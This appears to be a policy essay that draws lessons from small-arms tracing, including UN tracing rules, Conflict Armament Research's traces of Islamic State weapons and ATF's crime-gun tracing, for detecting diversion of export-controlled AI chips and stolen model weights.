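# Lessons from small-arms tracing for detecting diversion of AI chips and model weights

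## How tracing works, and what there is to trace in a chip or a model

Small-arms tracing means finding out how a gun got to where it is. Factories stamp serial numbers into weapons, and sellers and governments record who bought them. An investigator who finds a rifle in the wrong hands can use the number to follow it back through its recorded owners to the last lawful one. Police trace guns used in crimes, while arms investigators trace guns found in wars, usually to learn how an army's rifle reached an insurgent.

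AI accelerators are processors, such as Nvidia's H100 and Blackwell, built to train and run AI models. The United States restricts their export, but some reach buyers whom the restrictions are meant to exclude. Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has the file containing them can run the model, and some developers have lost control of theirs. Proposals to number and locate chips, or to mark weights, rest on the same idea as the serial number on a rifle, which is that a mark and a record should lead back to whoever let the item go. Rifles have had marks and records for much longer, so their history is a sensible place to look for ways the idea fails.

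### One rifle, from the factory to the answer

In a hypothetical case, a factory in country A makes a rifle in 2008, stamps the maker's name, the country and a serial number into the receiver (the part that houses the firing mechanism), and enters the number in a register. The defence ministry of country B buys the rifle along with several thousand others. B signs an end-user certificate, which names the ministry as the final holder and usually includes a promise not to pass the rifles on without A's consent. A's government licenses the export and files the paperwork. When the rifles arrive, B adds an import mark, a stamp of its country code and the year, and the army records which depot got which serial numbers.

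In 2019, soldiers in neighboring country C take the rifle from a dead insurgent, photograph its marks and pass the photographs to the official who handles such cases. Because the rifle has an import mark, the official can ask B directly to whom its army issued the rifle. Without that mark, C would have to ask A first. A would check the factory's register and reply that B bought the rifle, and C would then have to send a second request to B. Either way, the trace ends in B's army records, which show that the rifle went to a border post that insurgents overran in 2017.

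Each step has rules behind it, though weak ones. In 2001 the members of the United Nations adopted the Firearms Protocol, a treaty on the illicit manufacture and trafficking of firearms that civilians may own, which binds the states that join it. The same year they adopted the Programme of Action on small arms, a set of political promises that also covers the weapons of armies and police. Four years later the United Nations adopted a separate text on tracing, the *International Instrument to Enable States to Identify and Trace* (2005), usually known as the International Tracing Instrument.

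The instrument defines tracing as following a weapon from manufacture or import, along the lines of supply, to the point where it became illicit, which is the opposite direction from an investigator's work. States promise to mark every new weapon with the maker's name, the country of manufacture and a serial number, or with a code of simple geometric symbols and characters from which any state can identify the country. The mark must be on an exposed surface and readable without tools, preferably on a part whose destruction would permanently disable the weapon. It should also be recoverable "as far as technically possible" after someone has tried to remove it. Marking the year, model and calibre is optional.

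The Firearms Protocol obliges its parties to apply import marks, but under the instrument states need to do so only "to the extent possible". The Small Arms Survey (2006), a research institute in Geneva, called this a crucial weakness because many traces start from the import mark. In the example of the invented rifle, the import stamp meant there was one fewer government to contact.

The instrument sets a minimum of 30 years for keeping manufacturing records and 20 years for all others, including import and export records, though ideally states would keep them indefinitely. A company that closes has to hand its records to the state. The minimum is only ten years under both the Firearms Protocol and the Arms Trade Treaty of 2013, according to *Small Arms and Light Weapons Flows and Transfer Controls* (Giezendanner, Costa and colleagues, 2026). A government that kept records for only ten years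 could have discarded the record of a 2008 sale in 2018, a year before the soldiers in country C picked up the rifle. Because a rifle can work for 70 years, even a 30-year minimum can expire while it is still usable.

Governments send tracing requests to each other through contact points that each state names, and Interpol can help if a state wants it to. The requesting state must explain why it considers the weapon illicit, describe its markings and the circumstances in which it was found, and say how it will use the information. The receiving state promises to acknowledge the request "within a reasonable time", with no fixed number of days. It may delay, limit or refuse its answer to protect a criminal investigation, confidential information or national security, if it gives its reasons.

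The instrument is not legally binding, so a state that ignores a trace request breaks a political promise but does not violate a treaty. The Small Arms Survey (2006) reported that negotiators still disagreed on the last day of their mandate over whether the instrument would be legal or political.

### How often states ask and answer

The newest figures come from a briefing the United Nations (2026) disarmament office gave member states on 1 June 2026. Of the 83 states that submitted national reports, 69 had tracing procedures and 54 worked with Interpol. Between 2022 and 2025, the number of tracing requests states issued rose by 400 percent and the number they received rose by 200 percent. The share of requests that produced a match rose from 42 percent in 2024 to 47 percent in 2025, but it was as low as 6 percent in some categories.

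These increases may mean that the tracing system is becoming active, but only 22 countries supplied any tracing data, and the number of states that report at all has dropped from 120 in 2018. The two growth figures also don't match. Each request has one state that issues it and another that receives it, so with complete reporting the two totals would rise together. Much of the traffic must be going to or from states that do not report it.

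Other counts are based on seized guns rather than trace requests. According to the United Nations' *Стрелковое оружие и легкие вооружения* (2025), the Russian edition of the Secretary-General's report on small arms, states with data traced an average of about 42 percent of seized weapons between 2016 and 2023. An earlier UN analysis of 14 states, cited by Giezendanner and colleagues, found that the origin or context was established in 28 percent of cases. States that can produce such numbers are presumably better organised, so the worldwide share is probably lower.

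Criminals also remove the marks. The disarmament office's study of obliterated markings collected answers from 38 states and data on more than 11,000 weapons. Of the states that responded, 90 percent had seized guns with the marks removed. Most of the people who removed them used grinders, drills and hand tools.

### Where weapons leave the lawful chain

Diversion is the loss of a controlled item from its authorised holder or use to an unauthorised one. Governments have never agreed on a single wording. *Assessing technologies to counter the diversion of small arms and light weapons* (Grand-Clément, 2024) uses a definition that covers any unlawful rerouting or appropriation, and divides a weapon's life into pre-export, transfer and post-delivery stages.

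Before export, a buyer can get a licence with a forged end-user certificate, or a manufacturing state can ship weapons to a rebel group it favours. In transit, a broker can send the cargo to another port. After delivery, soldiers can sell rifles from the depot. Years later, the lawful owner may lose the weapons in battle or give them to an ally, a retransfer often forbidden without the original supplier's consent.

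How often does each of these happen? The fullest count is in Conflict Armament Research's *Typology of Diversion* (2018), which draws on weapons that the London organisation's investigators had examined in 23 countries affected by conflict. They could fix the point of diversion in 1,072 cases:

| How the item left lawful hands | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Captured in battle | 321 | 30% |
| Lost from a state's custody, means unknown | 291 | 27% |
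| Supplied or passed on by a state | 236 | 22% |
| Leaked from badly guarded stocks | 124 | 12% |
| Lost when a state collapsed | 57 | 5% |
| Unclear | 43 | 4% |

Most of these losses happened after delivery. Only 44 cases, all involving one manufacturing country, went straight from the producer to an unauthorised user. In another 42, a state appears to have broken its own end-user certificate. For the cases in the second row, investigators traced the item to the government that last held it but did not learn how it got out.

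The organisation warns that its investigators go where security and local authorities let them, so the shares are no guide to the risk in any one region. The shares also describe only the cases that investigators solved, and I expect this bias to matter more if someone reads them as a picture of all diversion.

The organisation warns that its investigators go only where security and local authorities allow, so the shares cannot be used to judge the risk in any one region. Differences in how easily cases can be solved probably bias the shares more, because the table covers only the 1,072 solved cases out of 11,093. An import mark alone identifies the state that last held a rifle, but solving a covert retransfer depends on somebody admitting to it.

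### Five conditions, multiplied

The investigators gave four reasons why the other cases stayed open: the item was too old for records to survive, the party that passed it on had kept poor records, the item lacked identifying marks, or somebody in the chain did not reply. A trace is useful only if it meets five conditions. Three follow from these reasons: the item's mark can be read, records exist, and their holder answers. The other two are that someone finds the item and that someone acts on the result.

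The conditions form a chain, so their probabilities multiply. Let each one be the chance that a condition holds given that all the earlier ones did. Then

P(exposed) = P(found) × P(readable) × P(recorded) × P(answered)

and the share of diversions that lead to any consequence is that product times P(someone acts). Here is an example with illustrative numbers, which measure no real market. Suppose that authorities find 5 percent of diverted items, can read the mark on 80 percent of those, that records exist for 70 percent of the readable ones, and that the holder of the records answers half the time.

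| Illustrative case | Found | Readable | Recorded | Answered | Exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 5% | 80% | 70% | 50% | 1.4% |
| Every mark readable | 5% | 100% | 70% | 50% | 1.75% |
| Every mark readable, every sale recorded | 5% | 100% | 100% | 50% | 2.5% |
| Every request answered | 5% | 80% | 70% | 100% | 2.8% |
| Twice as many items found | 10% | 80% | 70% | 50% | 2.8% |

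Making every mark readable would raise the result from 1.4 to 1.75 percent. Because the result is a product, increasing any factor by a tenth increases the result by a tenth, but some factors have more room to grow than others. Readability can improve by a quarter at most, while the share of items found could in principle grow twentyfold. If authorities find only 5 percent of items, the result cannot exceed 5 percent, even with perfect marks, complete records and prompt answers.

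The invented numbers are plausible. Once an item is in hand, the remaining factors (80, 70 and 50 percent) multiply to 28 percent, which happens to match the share in the UN analysis of 14 states. Conflict Armament Research's rate is just under 10 percent, but it was working in war zones and looking for the exact point of diversion, which is harder to find. Nobody knows the true value of the 5 percent factor, because nobody can count the weapons that stay hidden.

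This should temper some hopes for better marking. At the June 2026 meeting, Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called for "end-to-end digital traceability" for all newly made weapons, with tamper-resistant marks and real-time records, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Programme of Action on Small Arms and Light Weapons* (2026). This corresponds to the third row of the table, which shows a real gain but still 2.5 percent. Grand-Clément reached a compatible view after asking practitioners to assess 14 technologies, from two-dimensional codes to radio tags. They thought the technologies were better at detecting or identifying diversion than at preventing it, and they saw infrastructure and cost as the main obstacles. Her pool of respondents was small and mostly Western.

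The arithmetic gives the chance of tracing a single item, but tracing one item can expose a whole scheme. A corrupt official who sells a hundred rifles is in trouble if investigators trace just one. With the starting numbers, the chance that authorities find at least one of the hundred with a legible mark is about 98 percent (1 − 0.96¹⁰⁰). However, rifles from a single sale depend on the same records and on the same record holder's willingness to answer, so the chance of exposing the scheme is roughly 0.98 × 0.7 × 0.5, or 34 percent, compared with 1.4 percent for tracing a single rifle. The trace is now most likely to fail at the records or the answer. The advantage shrinks when smugglers carry goods across a border a few at a time, the pattern that Giezendanner and colleagues call the "ant trade".

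### A chip inside a server inside a rack

AI accelerators are usually sold as part of a server. Nvidia designs the chip, a contract manufacturer in Taiwan makes it, and a company such as Dell or Supermicro builds the server. A typical H100 server holds eight accelerators. For the Blackwell generation, Nvidia also designed a rack that joins 72 accelerators into a single system. The server maker may sell directly to the company that will run the machines, or to a distributor, which sells to a reseller, which sells to a data centre. Some final customers never possess the hardware because they rent computing time from a cloud company.

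Chips and servers carry separate identifiers, and different companies keep the records. If someone swaps components, a server's label can stop matching the chips inside (the Supermicro case centered on false servers and moved serial numbers). The chip designer knows which server maker bought a given chip, but identifying later owners depends on what distributors and resellers have recorded and are willing to share. This is like tracing a gun with factory records that identify only the wholesaler.

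US law makes some of these sales illicit. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the office of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports with both civil and military uses, began to require a licence for sending the most powerful AI chips, and computers that contain them, to China. In October 2023 it tightened the limits, partly to catch chips that Nvidia had designed to fall just below them, and extended the licence requirement to more countries. The US has since both tightened and loosened the rules. Whether a sale needs a licence depends on how powerful the chip is, where it is going and who will use it. The requirement also covers resale abroad, so a reseller in Malaysia who sends a controlled server on to China needs an American licence just as an exporter in California does. In arms control this is called a rule on retransfer, and such rules are hard to enforce because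 the goods are far from the government that made the rule.

*Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance*, by Harithas at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, divides smuggling routes into initial procurement, evasion of customs controls, exit from the port, and transshipment through another country. It lists 11 possible tactics across these stages, all of them used before the goods reach a final destination. None corresponds to battlefield capture, the largest category for rifles. A diverted chip has usually been in dishonest hands since the first order, and the buyer helped to write the paperwork that should expose the buyer.

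Harithas infers that evasion is probably more common than people suppose, because smugglers can combine tactics and officials have underestimated the range of tactics available. He bases this on the opportunities for evasion, without a count of seized chips. His proposed remedies mostly concern records: certified distributors, approved shipping firms and digital waybills. One could also help find diverted goods, since shippers would have to tell the bureau when a consignment failed to arrive on time, and inspectors could then investigate.

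Chips are in some ways easier to trace than small arms. Grand-Clément lists why small arms are so easily diverted: anyone can use them, they are easy to hide, they last for decades, and they are made in huge numbers. A rack of accelerators needs a building with substantial power and cooling, and skilled people to run it. It is out of date within several years, so its records need not last for thirty. But chips are harder to trace at the first condition, which is that someone finds the item. Soldiers pick up rifles on battlefields and police take pistols from suspects, but a smuggled server goes into a locked hall in a country whose government may welcome it, where no foreign inspector will come across it by accident.

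### A file that is never missing

A more basic difference between weights and rifles or chips is that weights can be sent over a network. A model with one trillion parameters, each stored in one byte, is a one-terabyte file, or eight trillion bits. A link that carries ten billion bits per second moves it in 800 seconds, about 13 minutes. Storing each parameter in half a byte, which causes only a modest loss of quality in many models, cuts the time to under seven minutes. The file also fits on a pocket-sized drive.

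Copying weights also leaves the original in place. A quartermaster who counts rifles can find one missing, and a data centre can notice an empty slot in a rack, but a developer who checks its storage after a theft will find every file present and unchanged. Diversion of physical goods shows up in ownership records as a loss. Copying weights causes no such loss, so the useful record is a log of who read the file and how much data left the building, and it is useful only if somebody checks it. Seizing a stolen copy doesn't reverse the theft either, since the thief may have made more copies by then.

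US export law on model weights is still largely unsettled. In January 2025 the Commerce Department published a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. In May 2025 it announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. Licensing also depends on exporters applying for licences.

The five conditions still apply to a model, but in different ways. A copied model may surface on a public website, where anybody can find it within hours, or it may run on a private machine, where outsiders see at most the answers it produces. Copies are identical bit for bit, so they have no serial numbers unless the developer put a different mark in each one before handing it out. If the thief has trained the model further, investigators need statistical tests on the weights or the outputs to tell whether one set of weights descends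 from another. But the developer normally holds the records itself and has good reason to answer questions about its own loss, at least in private.

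## Islamic State's weapons in Iraq and Syria

In mid-2014 the jihadist group Islamic State captured Mosul and a large share of the Iraqi army's weapons in the region. Conflict Armament Research's *Weapons of the Islamic State* (2017) reports what a team of investigators found in three years of examining the group's weapons, starting on the front lines that July. Much of the arsenal probably came from defeated armies, as the American rifles in the group's videos suggested. But the group also had new rockets and missiles that the United States and Saudi Arabia had bought in Eastern Europe, apparently for rebels in Syria. In most cases the buyer had promised the seller not to pass them on.

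### From the front line to the trace request

The study covers 1,832 weapons and 40,984 units of ammunition, from rifle cartridges to rockets. Investigators spent 111 days examining them, on 84 site visits in Iraq and 27 in Syria, where border restrictions ended their access in September 2015. Iraqi and Kurdish forces let them into front-line positions and captured workshops. They photographed each item and its marks, recorded its GPS location and interviewed whoever was holding the weapons. They rarely relied on social media photos, because tracing often requires marks inside the weapon or out of the camera's view.

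The results went into iTrace, a public database that the European Union and Germany fund. According to WCO News, the magazine of the World Customs Organization, the project dates to a 2013 EU decision, and investigators can use its field records to trace a weapon through formal channels or compare it with weapons found elsewhere in the world.

For some items, the organisation also sent the manufacturer or its government a trace request with the item's marks, photographs and an account of where it was found. Manufacturers have 28 days to reply, according to *Industry Cooperation in Arms Supply Tracing*, an article in the trade newsletter WTTL. Replies are voluntary, and as a private body the organisation has no standing under the International Tracing Instrument.

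Investigators could not trace most of the ammunition. Nearly 93 percent of it was small-calibre, and the lot number, a code shared by everything from one production run, is usually on the box and not on the cartridge. Without the box, investigators can identify only the factory and perhaps the year.

### Where most of the arsenal came from

About 90 percent of the items (97 percent of the weapons and 87 percent of the ammunition) were in the standard calibres of the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact. China, Russia and Eastern European countries made most of the items. American factories made 2 percent of the weapons, far fewer than the videos suggested.

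The country of manufacture is a poor guide to who lost a weapon, since Iraq and Syria had been buying from these producers for decades. Investigators found better evidence on 171 weapons, which carried the arsenal mark that Iraq stamped on imports before 2003. Of the 67 replies that governments had sent by November 2017, 42 identified the Iraqi government as the original buyer. The organisation treats the combined 213 weapons, 12 percent of the 1,832, as the minimum share from Iraqi stocks. The true share must be higher, but Iraq's records were incomplete, Syria's were unavailable, and the Syrian army does not stamp its imports.

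Investigators could date only 47 percent of the weapons. Of those, more than 60 percent were made before 1990 and fewer than 2 percent in 2010 or later. The ammunition was newer, with more than 15 percent made in 2010 or later. Nearly 40 percent of the anti-armour rockets in Iraq were made between 2014 and 2017. By then Islamic State had stopped capturing large quantities of weapons from the Iraqi army, so some of these rockets must have come from elsewhere.

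### One missile, from Bulgaria to Ramadi

On 9 February 2016, at the end of the battle for the Iraqi city of Ramadi, federal police recovered the tube of a guided anti-tank missile from Islamic State. An investigator documented it nine days later. Its markings showed the model (9M111MB-1), the lot and the serial number (286).

On 5 May the organisation sent a trace request to Bulgaria, which answered on 8 June. A Bulgarian company, VMZ, had made the missile and exported it to the US Department of the Army on 12 December 2015 through a broker, Kiesler Police Supply of Indiana. The Army had signed the end-user certificate, and the recipient later sent Bulgaria a certificate confirming delivery. That November, Bulgarian licensing officials said that American end-user agreements for such exports contained clauses against retransfer.

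The missile went from a Bulgarian factory to Islamic State in at most 59 days, the fastest diversion the study found.

The documents trace the missile only as far as the US Army. The United States had not replied to the trace request when the study was published. Kiesler declined to comment by telephone and did not respond to a later email and fax. No one who held records explained how the missile got from the Army to Ramadi.

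Investigators had to fill that gap with other evidence. In December 2016 Jaysh al-Nasr, a rebel faction in western Syria, published photographs of its fighters with the same model of missile. It had the same lot number as the missile in Ramadi, and its serial number, 365, was 79 away. The United States had acknowledged supplying Syrian rebels through Jordan and Turkey. It had also given Soviet-type weapons to the Iraqi army, which could have lost the Ramadi missile in battle, but investigators had not seen similar items in Iraqi stocks. A second missile of the same model, recovered in Mosul in January 2017, had also gone from Bulgaria to the US Army.

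| Claim | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| VMZ made the missile | Marks, Bulgaria's reply | Documented |
| The US Army bought and received it | Export records, end-user and delivery certificates | Documented by the seller; no American reply |
| Islamic State had it within 59 days | Iraqi police account of the recovery | Good, if the police account is accurate |
| The United States passed it to Syrian rebels | Nearby serial number in a rebel photograph, known US policy, none in Iraqi stocks | Strong inference |
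| Islamic State got it from those rebels | General reports of captures and of rebel groups merging | Plausible; route unknown |

The serial number alone established very little. It let Bulgaria find the sale and later let investigators connect the tube to a photograph, but the organisation could not rule out that someone had supplied Islamic State directly from Jordan or Turkey.

### Broken promises, and sales without one

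The middle of the chain is partly visible in one other case. In July 2016 Islamic State released a video of equipment it had taken from the New Syrian Army, a rebel group that the United States had armed and trained. One crate held rockets from a Romanian lot. Romania had delivered 9,252 rockets from that lot to the US Army in December 2014, under a certificate that prohibited re-export. Investigators found more rockets from the lot in Fallujah, Tal Afar and Mosul. But Iraqi forces recovered the Fallujah rockets on 26 June, within days of the fight in which Islamic State took the crate, so those rockets had probably reached the group by another route.

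Saudi Arabia's purchases followed a similar pattern. Bulgaria confirmed that a rocket found in Ramadi had gone to the Saudi defence ministry in December 2014 for use by its land forces. The ministry had agreed not to re-export, lend or rent the rockets without written permission. Saudi Arabia did not reply to a trace request either. The European producers told the organisation that they regarded retransfer as diversion where an American agreement prohibited it.

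Some sales involved no promise not to re-export. In 2002 and 2003 Romania shipped rockets and thousands of rifles to an American company, United International Supplies, based on import certificates, which have no clause against re-export. Some of these weapons also ended up with Islamic State. The marks were legible and Romania answered promptly, but the United States had been free to send the weapons on, so the trace revealed no broken promise. In its wider count of diversions, Conflict Armament Research identified 150 retransfers where it could not tell whether the buyer had ever made such a promise. In nearly all of these cases it had asked a manufacturer and received no answer.

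### Who answers

Conflict Armament Research sent 3,087 trace requests worldwide between 2015 and 2019 and received 1,238 replies, a rate of 40 percent, according to its *A Case For Tracing*. That may be progress, since the Small Arms Survey (2009) had called a lack of cooperation from manufacturers and states the norm. Response rates varied widely, with seven European states answering more than 95 percent of the time.

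Replies were also not always useful. The organisation classed them as "expansive" if they gave everything it asked for or more, "permissive" if they gave enough to continue the trace, and "dissuasive" if they gave no useful information. Most were permissive, and about a quarter of those led to a request to the next party in the chain.

The missile case suggests why the average makes tracing look more effective than it is. The exporting state answered within five weeks because its paperwork was in order and its answer cleared it. The buyer, whose records would have identified the diversion, had much more to lose by answering.

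Missing records also stopped many traces. In 30 percent of the attempts, the record holder no longer existed, had destroyed or discarded the records, or had let them expire. Of 2,578 weapons with a known date of manufacture, 71 percent were older than the instrument's 20-year minimum for keeping export records.

Tracing can depend on luck, as it did for a Belgian rifle from the Syrian town of Kobane. Belgium's government had accidentally destroyed its arms export records for 1975 to 1979, but could still connect the serial number to an October 1979 factory order that had gone to Pakistan. Pakistan confirmed that it had received the rifle but could not say what happened to it next. Investigators suspected that it had passed through Libya because the cartridges loaded in it matched types found there. This is a reasonable guess, but no records confirm it.

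Sales records can also lack the detail needed to trace an item. In former Islamic State bomb workshops across Iraq, investigators repeatedly found drums of aluminium paste, an ingredient of homemade explosives, from one Istanbul distributor, Metkim. The drums were clearly labelled and the company replied to investigators, but it couldn't identify the customer because it did not record sales by lot number. A chip distributor that logs quantities but not serial numbers would likewise be unable to identify who bought a particular chip.

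Ammunition is also hard to trace because producers split lots between several buyers, whom investigators have to eliminate one at a time. Bulgaria told them that rockets from a lot found near Fallujah in June 2016 had gone to one American company and one Serbian company. They could rule out the American buyer, whose shipment reached a US port only a week before Iraqi forces intercepted the rockets. Serbia replied that its company had flown 960 rockets to Burundi in 2014. Burundi had certified delivery, and the air crew supplied undated photographs of soldiers unloading ammunition there. The Serbian company said Burundi still had the rockets, but investigators got no response when they asked to see them. A post-shipment visit, which exporting governments can make a condition of sale, might have settled the question.

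### Removed marks

In Kobane, investigators found two Chinese rifles on which someone had milled off the markings and painted the bare metal black. In 2013 the same investigators had documented hundreds of rifles of the same type, with the same milling and paint, among armed groups in South Sudan, and had established that Sudan's intelligence service supplied them. The rifles in both places also contained cartridges made by the same Chinese factory in 2008. The investigators concluded that both sets of rifles probably came from the same source, though they could not say whether China, Sudan or a middleman had sent the two rifles to Syria.

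In effect the method of removal had become an identifying mark, and packaging could serve as one too. Four rockets of different ages and from different factories were found in identical plastic bags, all sealed with the same waffle pattern from the heating bar of the sealing machine. Somebody had evidently packed them together after they left their factories. Romania had sold one of the four to United International Supplies. The organisation pointed out that people repack ammunition for innocent reasons, such as damaged boxes. It is harder to think of an innocent reason for another group of rockets, whose markings someone had ground off before bagging them.

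When a weapon's marks survived but trace requests went unanswered, investigators compared its serial number with those of other weapons. They matched 854 weapons with at least one other of the same type, factory and year and a close serial number, which produced 240 sets. One cache south of Mosul held 122 Chinese light machine guns with consecutive or nearly consecutive numbers. Such a run is good evidence that the guns left one lawful owner together, though it doesn't identify the owner. Investigators can make this comparison without any government's cooperation.

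People still remove identifying marks from weapons. In 2025, Conflict Armament Research described a pattern of obliterated markings on weapons that Bahrain seized between 2013 and 2018. It linked these weapons to smuggling across the Gulf by features they shared with cargoes intercepted at sea.

### How far the findings reach

In Syria the investigators worked only in the Kurdish-held north-east, and Iraqi units had no common register of captured weapons, so the data are incomplete. Investigators found cartridges for American-type rifles at 20 sites, but weapons that fire them at only eight. Soldiers prize these rifles, and the organisation suspects that some had changed hands before its teams arrived. The 2 percent figure for American-made weapons is therefore probably too low.

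A single find can also change the totals. The cache south of Mosul held 61 Chinese medium machine guns as well as the 122 light ones, and these 183 weapons make up a tenth of the sample. If the investigators had missed that site, China's share would have been noticeably lower.

Identification by eye can also be disputed. When the organisation asked Romania about 23 items it had judged to be Romanian, Romania confirmed 12. It said the other 11 either were not Romanian or had serial numbers that its manufacturers could not identify. Independent experts agreed with the investigators, but disagreement on nearly half the items is a reason to treat country shares as approximate.

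The individual traces are much stronger evidence than the percentages. The study gives the dates of the requests and replies, and governments often enclosed copies of the certificates. However, the organisation chose which items to trace and favoured significant ones, so the traces do not show what share of the arsenal came from foreign supplies to Syrian rebels. The organisation still concluded that these supplies gave Islamic State far more weapons than capture alone would have. This is well supported for anti-armour rockets, because so many were new and had demonstrably gone to foreign buyers, but the evidence is thin for rifles, most of which were decades old.

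The missile's two-month interval was not typical. In its wider count, Conflict Armament Research could date the items in 616 cases. Those made since 2010 were the largest group, but some weapons dated from the 1940s. More recent work on jihadist groups in the central Sahel suggests shorter intervals, at least for ammunition. In 2024, Conflict Armament Research reported that a growing proportion of the cartridges it had documented there were less than ten years old when they were diverted.

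Even the fastest trace came too late to prevent the diversion. The missile had left the factory six months before Bulgaria answered, and the public learned of the diversion after two years. The trace's value therefore depended on how suppliers handled later sales.

### What suppliers changed

EU rules oblige member states to consider whether a buyer has kept its re-export promises before licensing more exports to it. The organisation told the producing governments about each case as soon as it was confirmed. But the study names no government that then refused the United States or Saudi Arabia a licence, and the dates of one Romanian sale suggest that deliveries continued. In January 2016 Romania confirmed, in reply to a trace request, that a machine gun recovered from Islamic State had been sold to the US Army under a clause against re-export. Six weeks later it delivered 7,356 rockets to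 the same buyer on the same terms, and in September 2017 investigators found one of them in Mosul. The certificate for the rockets was already a year old, though, and one machine gun is weak grounds for cancelling a large order from an ally.

Governments and companies acted more readily when the goods were commercial or the culprit was a company. Belgian police used Conflict Armament Research's data in investigations into bomb components. In June 2016 Turkey suspended sales of the nitrate fertiliser that Islamic State was using in explosives, after two car bombings and a report by Conflict Armament Research, though the bombings may well have influenced the decision more. A drone manufacturer electronically blocked its products from flying in Iraq and Syria, but it did so before receiving any trace request, and it did not share its sales records.

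In an older case, a supplier country responded forcefully to a trace. United Nations investigators identified Serbian rifles in Liberia that were meant for Nigeria but had reached forces under Charles Taylor, in breach of an arms embargo. In 2003 Serbia revoked every arms-trading licence held by the company responsible, Temex, and ordered Serbian manufacturers to stop dealing with it (Small Arms Survey, 2009). Temex depended on Serbian licences to stay in the arms business. Bulgaria and Romania had no comparable power over the US Army, and refusing to supply it would have lost them a major customer.

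## Crime guns in the United States and Mexico

The investigators who traced Islamic State's weapons depended on manufacturers and governments that were free to ignore their requests. In the United States, licensed gun companies must keep sales records and answer questions about them from the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), which asks hundreds of thousands of times a year. ATF can identify a buyer for about four in five of the guns that American police submit, though the gun has usually changed hands by then. It identifies a buyer much less often for guns found in Mexico.

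### From the serial number to the buyer's form

Police who recover a pistol send its maker, importer, model, calibre and serial number to ATF's National Tracing Center in West Virginia, usually through a web application called eTrace. Staff ask the maker or importer which wholesaler bought the pistol, then ask the wholesaler which dealer bought it. The dealer finds the Form 4473 that the buyer filled in at the counter and gives ATF the buyer's name. ATF's *eTrace Fact Sheet* (2025) describes the goal as finding the last known individual purchaser. The Gun Control Act of 1968 created the requirements to mark guns and keep records, and companies must answer a trace request within 24 hours.

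ATF has to make these calls because it has no list of who owns which gun. Congress banned a federal gun registry in 1986, according to Mone (2023) in *ATF handcuffed by archaic records system*. Gun-rights groups fear that the government could use a registry to confiscate guns. When a dealer goes out of business, however, its records go to ATF. Staff can search these by serial number but not by name, according to Parsons (2026) in *ATF Proposal Would Make Older Crime Guns Untraceable*, an article for the gun-control group Everytown. ATF completed 46 percent of traces in 2022 and 2023 with closed dealers' records, according to its *Crime Gun Tracing Updates and New Analysis*.

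ATF can trace a gun quickly when the request is urgent. After a gunman killed seven people at a parade in Highland Park, Illinois, in July 2022, ATF traced the rifle he had left behind, and police arrested him within hours, according to ATF (2026). But only about 1 percent of trace requests between 2017 and 2021 were urgent, and a routine trace typically takes a week or more. A searchable register would cut that to seconds for the guns it covered, but it might not cover every gun. After a mass shooting in Los Angeles County in January 2023, a search of California's system found no record of a recovered gun, and ATF's trace identified the suspect.

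Dealers may soon be able to discard some older records. Parsons estimates that ATF's proposed rule on record retention could hinder about 50,000 traces a year. That is plausible if ATF returns to the 20-year limit that applied until 2022. About 13 percent of the guns ATF traced to a buyer between 2017 and 2021 were more than 20 years past their last recorded sale. At the 2023 volume, that would be about 53,000 guns a year. The Gun Violence Prevention Task Force (2026), a group of House members, also objected in August that ATF's proposed rules would hinder tracing.

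### Where the traces stop

ATF's *Facts and Figures for Fiscal Year 2025* reports that the agency received 654,879 trace requests that year. ATF's most detailed national analysis ends with 2023. In that year, the agency identified a buyer for 79.8 percent of the 515,121 guns that police had recovered in the United States and submitted for tracing, up from 74.7 percent in 2017.

ATF's *Crime Guns Recovered and Traced Within the United States and Its Territories* (2024) explains why 439,716 of the 1.92 million traces from 2017 to 2021 did not reach a buyer:

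| Reason | Guns | Share of all requests |
|---|---|---|
| Police gave incomplete or invalid details | 137,765 | 7.2% |
| Dealer's record missing | 95,395 | 5.0% |
| Gun too old, or made before the 1968 law | 65,945 | 3.4% |
| Serial number partial or obliterated | 48,601 | 2.5% |
| Gun had gone to a government body | 25,904 | 1.3% |
| Other | 66,106 | 3.4% |

These figures allow a rough estimate of two of the five conditions. If the first and fourth rows count as unreadable marks, ATF had a usable mark for 90 percent of the guns. If the second and third count as missing records, records existed for 91 percent of those guns. The table has no row for refusals to answer, whereas most of Conflict Armament Research's requests went unanswered. The legal duty to answer is probably the biggest advantage American police have over investigators in war zones. The most common failure, bad data from the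 police, is also the cheapest to fix.

ATF enforces record-keeping rules lightly. It made 8,472 compliance inspections in fiscal 2025. At that rate, inspecting every dealer, pawnbroker, gun maker and importer once would take about nine years. The most common violation, cited 40,763 times, was failing to keep accurate and timely records of guns coming in and going out. Inspectors recommended revoking 83 licences.

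### What many traces show

A trace gives police the name of a gun's buyer. ATF can also look for patterns across thousands of traces, starting with the "time to crime", the interval between a gun's last known retail sale and its recovery by police. A time to crime of under three years can indicate trafficking, because someone who buys a gun to pass on to criminals has no reason to keep it for long. In 2023 the median was 2.9 years, and 20 percent of traced guns had a time to crime of under a year.

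ATF used these intervals to test whether criminals get most of their guns by theft. Thieves generally don't know how old a gun is before they steal it, so stolen guns should have roughly the same mix of ages as all guns sold. Guns sold in 2022 made up 6.7 percent of sales over the previous 20 years, but 22 percent of the guns from that period that police recovered in 2023 and ATF traced. ATF concluded that buyers and dealers were diverting many guns soon after sale. The comparison supports this conclusion but doesn't prove it, because new guns are easier to trace than old ones and thieves who rob shops also get new guns.

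The median time-to-crime also depends on how many guns people buy. It fell from 4.2 years in 2017 to 2.1 in 2021, after a record year for gun sales in 2020, and then rose again. A surge in sales puts more new guns into circulation, so the median can fall even if traffickers are no more active.

Repeat buying is another sign of trafficking. Dealers must tell ATF when one person buys two or more handguns within five business days, and in four states on the Mexican border the rule also covers certain rifles. In 2023 about 9.5 percent of the guns traced to a buyer came from such multiple sales. An Atlanta dealer reported young men paying cash for military-style guns in bulk. ATF traced about 116 guns in the investigation, and the traces led to other dealers and buyers and eventually to a group smuggling guns to Mexico under the direction of an inmate in a Georgia prison.

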